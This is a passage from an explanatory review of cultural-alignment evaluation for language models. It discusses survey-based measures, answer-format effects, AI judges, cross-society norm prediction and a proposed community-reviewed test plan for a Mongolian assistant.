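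Some loss is unavoidable, because a short description can't fully determine a person's answer. Ziaei estimates that the best possible single guesses would keep a spread of about 0.31. The spread of the model's guesses for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya was below that level, so they left out differences that could have been inferred from the descriptions. The study used only six questions, all in English, and the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The gap between Western and other countries was small or absent in a smaller Qwen model.

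Making the model's choice of words more random hardly increased the spread of its answers. Reinforcement learning that rewarded each answer according to how common it was among real respondents didn't help either. This reward is highest when a model always gives the most common answer, and the spread in the smaller model fell from 0.73 to 0.21. Sending 5% of the questions to a different model that had no survey training raised the overall spread from 0.51 to 0.62 and Nigeria's from 0.13 to 0.36, but that model was right only 39% of the time, so some of the added variety was probably error.

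The choice of score can also hide the problem. When Wang and colleagues based their norms on all the survey answers, ranked by popularity, instead of only the most common ones, their largest model's score fell from 68.24 to 65.94. They suggest that the extra information introduced noise, but their score counts only the most common answer as correct, so information about less common answers could hardly have improved it.

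Restoring the right percentages wouldn't be enough either, because people's answers to different questions are correlated. For example, religious people may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model that picks each answer separately from a table of percentages would produce simulated people whose answers lack these correlations. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that one version of Mistral matched Americans' average answers about as closely as some Western countries match each other. Yet the correlations between its answers differed more from the American pattern than those of any two countries in the comparison differed from each other.

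Less varied answers are sometimes acceptable in an assistant. Ziaei's survey-trained model predicted that all 1,544 respondents would say a man is "never" justified in beating his wife, although the Kenyan average was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. That is a poor prediction, but an assistant should give every user the same answer to this question. Losing variety does more harm on questions where a community holds several reasonable views, such as how much say parents should have in their child's career.

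On subjects where views differ, developers can write several versions of the same request: one where the user wants to follow her parents' wishes, one where she has already decided against them, and one where she hasn't said. The training data would contain a different good answer for each, and in the third the assistant would ask what she wants. Reviewers who hold the less common view should check the answers to these requests again after training, since these answers are the most likely to have changed.

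## Testing whether a model follows local values

Once a model has a specification, the developer has to test whether the model acts on it. Most researchers would start with survey questions, because people have already answered them and comparing the model's answers with theirs takes little effort.

### What survey tests can show

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, checked how stable models' survey answers are. They asked 12 models the ten questions that place countries on Inglehart and Welzel's map. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and AceGPT, which its developers trained for Arabic speakers.

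They measured two kinds of noise. To find out how much answers vary by chance, they repeated each question ten times with the same prompt. To find out how much wording matters, they used 30 versions of the system prompt in a neutral, friendly or combative tone. All 30 told the model to answer as an ordinary human being. For model $m$ and question $q$, the noise-to-signal ratio is

$$\text{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}.$$

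The numerator contains the standard deviations of the model's answers across repetitions and across prompts. The denominator is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that one model's answers vary more than the average answers differ between models.

Three of the 120 model–question pairs dropped out because the model refused to answer. Noise exceeded signal in 49 of the other 117. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer from its original one in 25 of 29 rewordings.

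The count of 49 needs careful interpretation because the denominator, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the "cultural signal", measures the spread between models, not between human cultures. If all 12 models gave nearly the same answer, the signal would almost vanish and even a fairly steady model would fail. The formula is also strict because it adds the two noise terms directly. If they are 0.6 and 0.8 and the signal is 1.2, the ratio is 1.4/1.2, or 1.17. But if the two kinds of noise are independent, their combined size is only $\sqrt{0.6^2+0.8^2}=1.0$, and the ratio falls to 0.83.

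Averaging 25 independent answers cuts random noise to a fifth, but it doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's tone, because a friendly prompt may push every answer in the same direction. A developer should therefore test with the system prompt the product will use.

Despite the noise, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map landed in its self-expression half, whether their developers were American, European or Chinese. Their average position was close to what an earlier study found for GPT models. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found a similar lean across eleven languages. But the ten models were widely scattered on the map's other axis, which runs from traditional to secular values. It is reasonable to say that models lean towards Western values, but a small gap on the map doesn't show that one model is closer to Sweden than another.

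### Forced answers and open answers

*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) tested how much the answer format affects models' survey answers. Five models answered as a married, well-educated 52-year-old man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. They used four formats: picking an option, picking from the same options in reverse order, writing an opinion with a clear stance, and writing freely. GPT-4o then matched the written opinions to survey options, with 95.7% accuracy in a check of 200 opinions.

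On the World Values Survey questions, the original multiple-choice format gave the most exact matches with people's answers in only a third of cases in English and a fifth in local languages. Reversing the order of the options often changed the scores by 3 to 15 points. When Llama 3.3 played a man from Berlin in German, its score rose from 51% with fixed options to 87% when it wrote freely.

Kabir and colleagues' results don't quite support their conclusion that open questions give a more accurate picture, because the open versions changed the content as well as the format. For example, a scale for how justifiable abortion is became the claim "Abortion is always justifiable." They used only ten World Values Survey questions, so a single answer could change the exact-match score by ten points. The published figures for Bengali also look wrong, since three of the four columns repeat the English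 figures for Bangladesh, shifted by one column. Whichever format scores higher, developers should test the one their users will encounter, which for a chatbot is usually an open request.

Multiple-choice questions can also make a model seem to understand more than it does. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) used Igbo community sources to write 296 questions about subjects such as kinship, funerals and proverbs. On a sample of 59 questions, they compared how often models chose the correct answer with how often they explained it correctly. GPT-4o mini chose correctly 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%.

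Some of the wrong options may have been too easy to reject. For example, one wrong option claims that a proverb about sharing first with the extended family and then with the nuclear family promotes "absolute egalitarianism". The marking may also have been harsh. Only one linguist marked the explanations and gave each one the same mark for accuracy as for richness, which suggests that both marks reflect a single overall impression. Even so, harsh marking is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

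Language made a large difference too. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 99.0% of the time in English but only 46.1% in Igbo, a gap its developer would have missed by testing only in English.

### What models emphasize about a culture

In *Cultural Authenticity*, van Liemt and colleagues compared how people and models describe a culture. For each of nine countries, their Cultural Importance Vector lists the share of labels given to people's survey answers that fell into each category, such as architecture or customs.

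The second list, the Cultural Representation Vector, comes from the model being tested. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 85 prompts about a country's culture and gave each prompt to the tested model five times. Gemini 2.5 Pro then noted which categories each of the 425 responses mentioned, and the researchers converted the totals into shares.

One of their measures of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions and 0 when they have no category in common. Take an invented example with three categories:

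| | Architecture | Customs | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Model B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

For people and model A, we multiply the shares category by category, add the results, and divide by the lengths of the two lists:

$$\frac{0.60\times0.30+0.30\times0.35+0.10\times0.35}{\sqrt{0.60^2+0.30^2+0.10^2}\times\sqrt{0.30^2+0.35^2+0.35^2}}=\frac{0.320}{0.678\times0.579}\approx0.82.$$

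Model B scores 0.85. Both scores are fairly high, although neither model has noticed that people care mostly about one category.

For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, similarity fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such trend. Nine countries is a small sample for establishing a trend, and Gemini may have had an advantage because it wrote the prompts and labelled the responses. All three models are now old, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

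The researchers also calculated each model's errors by subtracting people's shares from the model's shares. The errors correlated at .968 to .977 between pairs of models. The researchers conclude that the models have a common bias from their training and that switching models would hardly help.

Much of this correlation may arise because every model's errors are calculated from the same human figures. In the example above, model A's errors are −0.30, 0.05 and 0.25, and model B's are −0.25, 0 and 0.25. These correlate at .99, although the two models' own shares correlate at −.5. In the real data, nearly half of people's labels were for architecture, but any model that mentioned all the categories equally often, as an encyclopedia might, would give it about 9%. The labelling makes such even shares more likely, because one word about food counts as much as three paragraphs.

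The study is also a poor guide to values. Because people mostly named buildings, a model could improve its score by writing more about cathedrals and less about how to treat one's parents. The cosine score measures what a model emphasizes when it describes a country, not how it behaves when somebody there asks for help.

### Stories judged by the people they describe

The African study of AI-generated stories came closer to testing conduct, because participants judged whether characters behaved as people in their community would. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, 19 representatives of the Hausa, Kikuyu, Luo, AmaXhosa and Xichangana communities assessed 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. Working alone, each person highlighted words and parts of pictures that felt right or wrong, then scored the story from 0 to 100. They then met in 15 focus groups to explain their judgments,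 discuss the stories they disagreed on, and compare the best and worst.

In the individual ratings, people marked 86% of the highlighted passages as fitting their community, but they could not highlight what a story left out. In the focus groups, an AmaXhosa participant called one story "a story anybody from any culture could narrate", and a Luo participant made a similar complaint about another. Such stories contained few mistakes but little local detail. In another story, a correct Kikuyu name felt "thrown in" because the details around it came from other cultures, though someone judging the name alone would probably have approved of it.

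The discussions also showed why people objected. A Xichangana participant explained that nobody wears a hat to a hospital consultation because it is disrespectful. Another noticed that the Portuguese wording used the gerund as Brazilians do. A developer could add the point about hats to a specification, whereas a score of 25 out of 100 would only show that something was wrong.

A confident speaker can change other people's minds in a group discussion, so having people rate the stories alone first was a good precaution. Each community had about four representatives, too few to represent all its ages and regions, and their scores didn't always agree. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the Hausa representatives reached 0.81 and the Xichangana representatives only 0.33. The Xichangana figure is low partly because the representatives gave nearly every story a low score, which left little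 variation to agree on.

### Whether an AI can do the judging

Human judges are slow and expensive, so many developers have a second model score the answers. The African study tested five AI judges. Their scores correlated with those of the Luo representatives at .82 to .89, but no judge reliably followed the AmaXhosa scores, and the judges rated the Xichangana stories 35 to 45 points too high. A developer who had tested a judge only on Luo stories could have released stories that felt foreign to Xichangana readers.

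AI judges seem better at assessing language than culture. When Uzor and colleagues compared Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings with their linguist's, agreement was 0.83 on language quality but below 0.12 on cultural accuracy, where 0 is the level expected by chance. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) accordingly advises researchers to distinguish linguistic competence from cultural competence.

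*CultureConverse* (2026) reports a more favourable result from East and Southeast Asia. Its AI judge, GPT-5 mini, agreed with 42 local annotators 90.1% of the time, slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other (87.5%). The researchers still accept the judge only for comparing average scores and leave questions of cultural truth to experts.

Part of the difficulty is that people in different countries apply different standards. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) had 60 people in 12 countries judge short dialogues. One question was whether an AI endorses a delusion by helping with a practical task based on it. The majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one of 11 such questions, and on four, some countries answered yes and others no. The AI judges' verdicts varied less from country to country. With only five people per country, one person could change a majority,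 so the exact counts are uncertain. *Jury Duty* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting how well an AI judge agrees with each of several cultural groups, rather than one overall figure.

### A problem that only a shared survey could reveal

A panel in Nairobi can tell whether an answer suits Kenyans, but researchers need to ask the same questions in many places to find out whether the model would give much the same answer in Cairo or Seoul.

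*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested how well GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could predict 90 societies' average ratings of how appropriate 150 scenarios were. More than 25,000 people had rated the scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Each scenario combined one of 15 kinds of behaviour, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, with one of ten situations.

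A model can misjudge the size of the differences between societies or their pattern. Suppose three societies rate a behaviour −1, 0 and 1. Predictions of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 have the right pattern, but the differences are half as large as they should be. Predictions of 1, −1 and 0 are as spread out as the real ratings, but the values are matched to the wrong societies.

The four models made both mistakes. The differences they predicted were on average 43% to 49% of the measured size, and their predictions correlated with the real ratings across societies at only .23 to .33. They did best on kissing and flirting and poorly on ordinary acts such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour, so models learn more about them. Within each society, the models' ratings were more spread out than people's, so avoiding extreme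 numbers doesn't explain why the predicted differences were too small.

Prompting in local languages raised the correlations slightly, by .04 to .12. But none of the models' ratings reflected the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in Arabic or English. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own predictions for the United States, and the fourth model's ratings were second closest to its US predictions. Real American ratings were not especially close to these defaults, so the models seem to default to inaccurate predictions of American ratings.

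The survey has limits too. On average, 70% of the participants in each society were students, although asking GPT-5 to predict students' ratings hardly improved the match. The comparison also assumes that people everywhere use the rating scale in the same way. And because the survey used a fixed list of 15 behaviours, it couldn't have revealed a norm like *gai bolokhgüi*. But interviews conducted country by country would probably not have shown that models make societies look too similar.

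### A test plan

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, argue that cultural alignment makes sense only as a property of individual interactions, not of a model in general. They recommend ethnographic research on real conversations and feedback from users. Taken strictly, their argument would rule out judging a model as a whole, but a developer has to decide whether to release it. A reasonable compromise is to have local people judge a sample of realistic interactions.

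Suppose the developer of the Mongolian assistant wants to test the entry on *gai bolokhgüi*. After the entry is finished, interviewers collect 40 new cases from people who didn't help to write it. The developer keeps these cases out of the entry and the training examples, so the model can't pass by repeating what it has seen. In some cases, something such as an urgent illness should outweigh the worry about being a burden. The developer also adds ten unrelated requests, such as one about a bus timetable, to check whether the model mentions burdens where they're irrelevant.

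Mongolian speakers turn the cases into open requests, worded as a user would write them. The requests shouldn't name the value or the country unless a user naturally would. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (Branco, Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a hint can help. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 36% of the paper's questions about Portuguese culture correctly, but 78% when the prompt told it to assume a Portuguese context. Those questions tested facts, but a hint could just as easily inflate scores on a test of values. The developer should also keep the requests off the public internet, as Branco and colleagues do with their questions, so that nobody trains a model on them.

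The model answers each request in three wordings, five times each. Fifteen answers are enough to reveal unstable behaviour but not rare failures. If $n$ independent answers contain no serious failure, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

That is 18% for 15 answers and 1% for 300. For the few requests where a bad answer could hurt someone, such as one from a person hiding an illness, 300 runs are worthwhile. An AI judge can pick out suspicious answers for people to read, provided the developer has first checked its judgments against those of Mongolian judges.

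For the main comparison, five local judges read two answers to each of the 40 requests, one from the model with the entry and one from the model without it, without knowing which is which. Each judge chooses the better answer alone and writes down a reason, and then the group discusses the requests it disagreed on. Some of the judges should have had no part in the specification. If the entry made no difference, the model with it would win between 14 and 26 of the 40 requests 96% of the time, so the developer should claim an improvement only if that model wins at least 27. The developer should also report the split votes, because younger judges may consistently prefer the answer that loses.

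The judges' reasons help to locate the fault:

| What the judges report | What to check | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| The answer ignores the value | Whether the answer improves when the entry is placed directly in the prompt | If it does, fix the search; if not, add training examples or use a stronger model |
| The answer brings up the value where it doesn't belong | The "when it applies" field | Narrow the field and add a counter-case |
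| The answer is good in one wording and bad in another | Whether the search found the entry both times | Add more situations and phrasings to the entry |
| The answer follows the entry, but people dislike it | Whether the entry is wrong or the community is divided | Reopen the entry |

A developer that serves several communities also needs a common set of situations. Twenty would be enough, such as borrowing money from a cousin or disagreeing with a manager. People in every community rate the same possible responses to each situation, and the model predicts their ratings. The developer can then use the two measures from the everyday-norms study to see whether the model treats the communities as more alike than they are. The set should stay small because its topics come from outside at least some of the communities. As with any shared questionnaire, the developer needs to check that people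 in different communities understand the questions the same way.

After release, anyone in the community should be able to challenge an entry, ideally by submitting the conversation that went wrong. A paid panel of community members, including some who hold minority views, then decides within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, whether to keep, change or suspend the entry. Because only the panel can change an entry, it is harder for one influential leader to rewrite it. The developer publishes each decision with its reasons and adds every confirmed failure to the tests.

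The developer should repeat the tests whenever the entry or the model changes, since a new model may respond differently to the same text. The original 40 cases become less useful as people revise the entry after watching the model fail on them, so each round should include some new cases.
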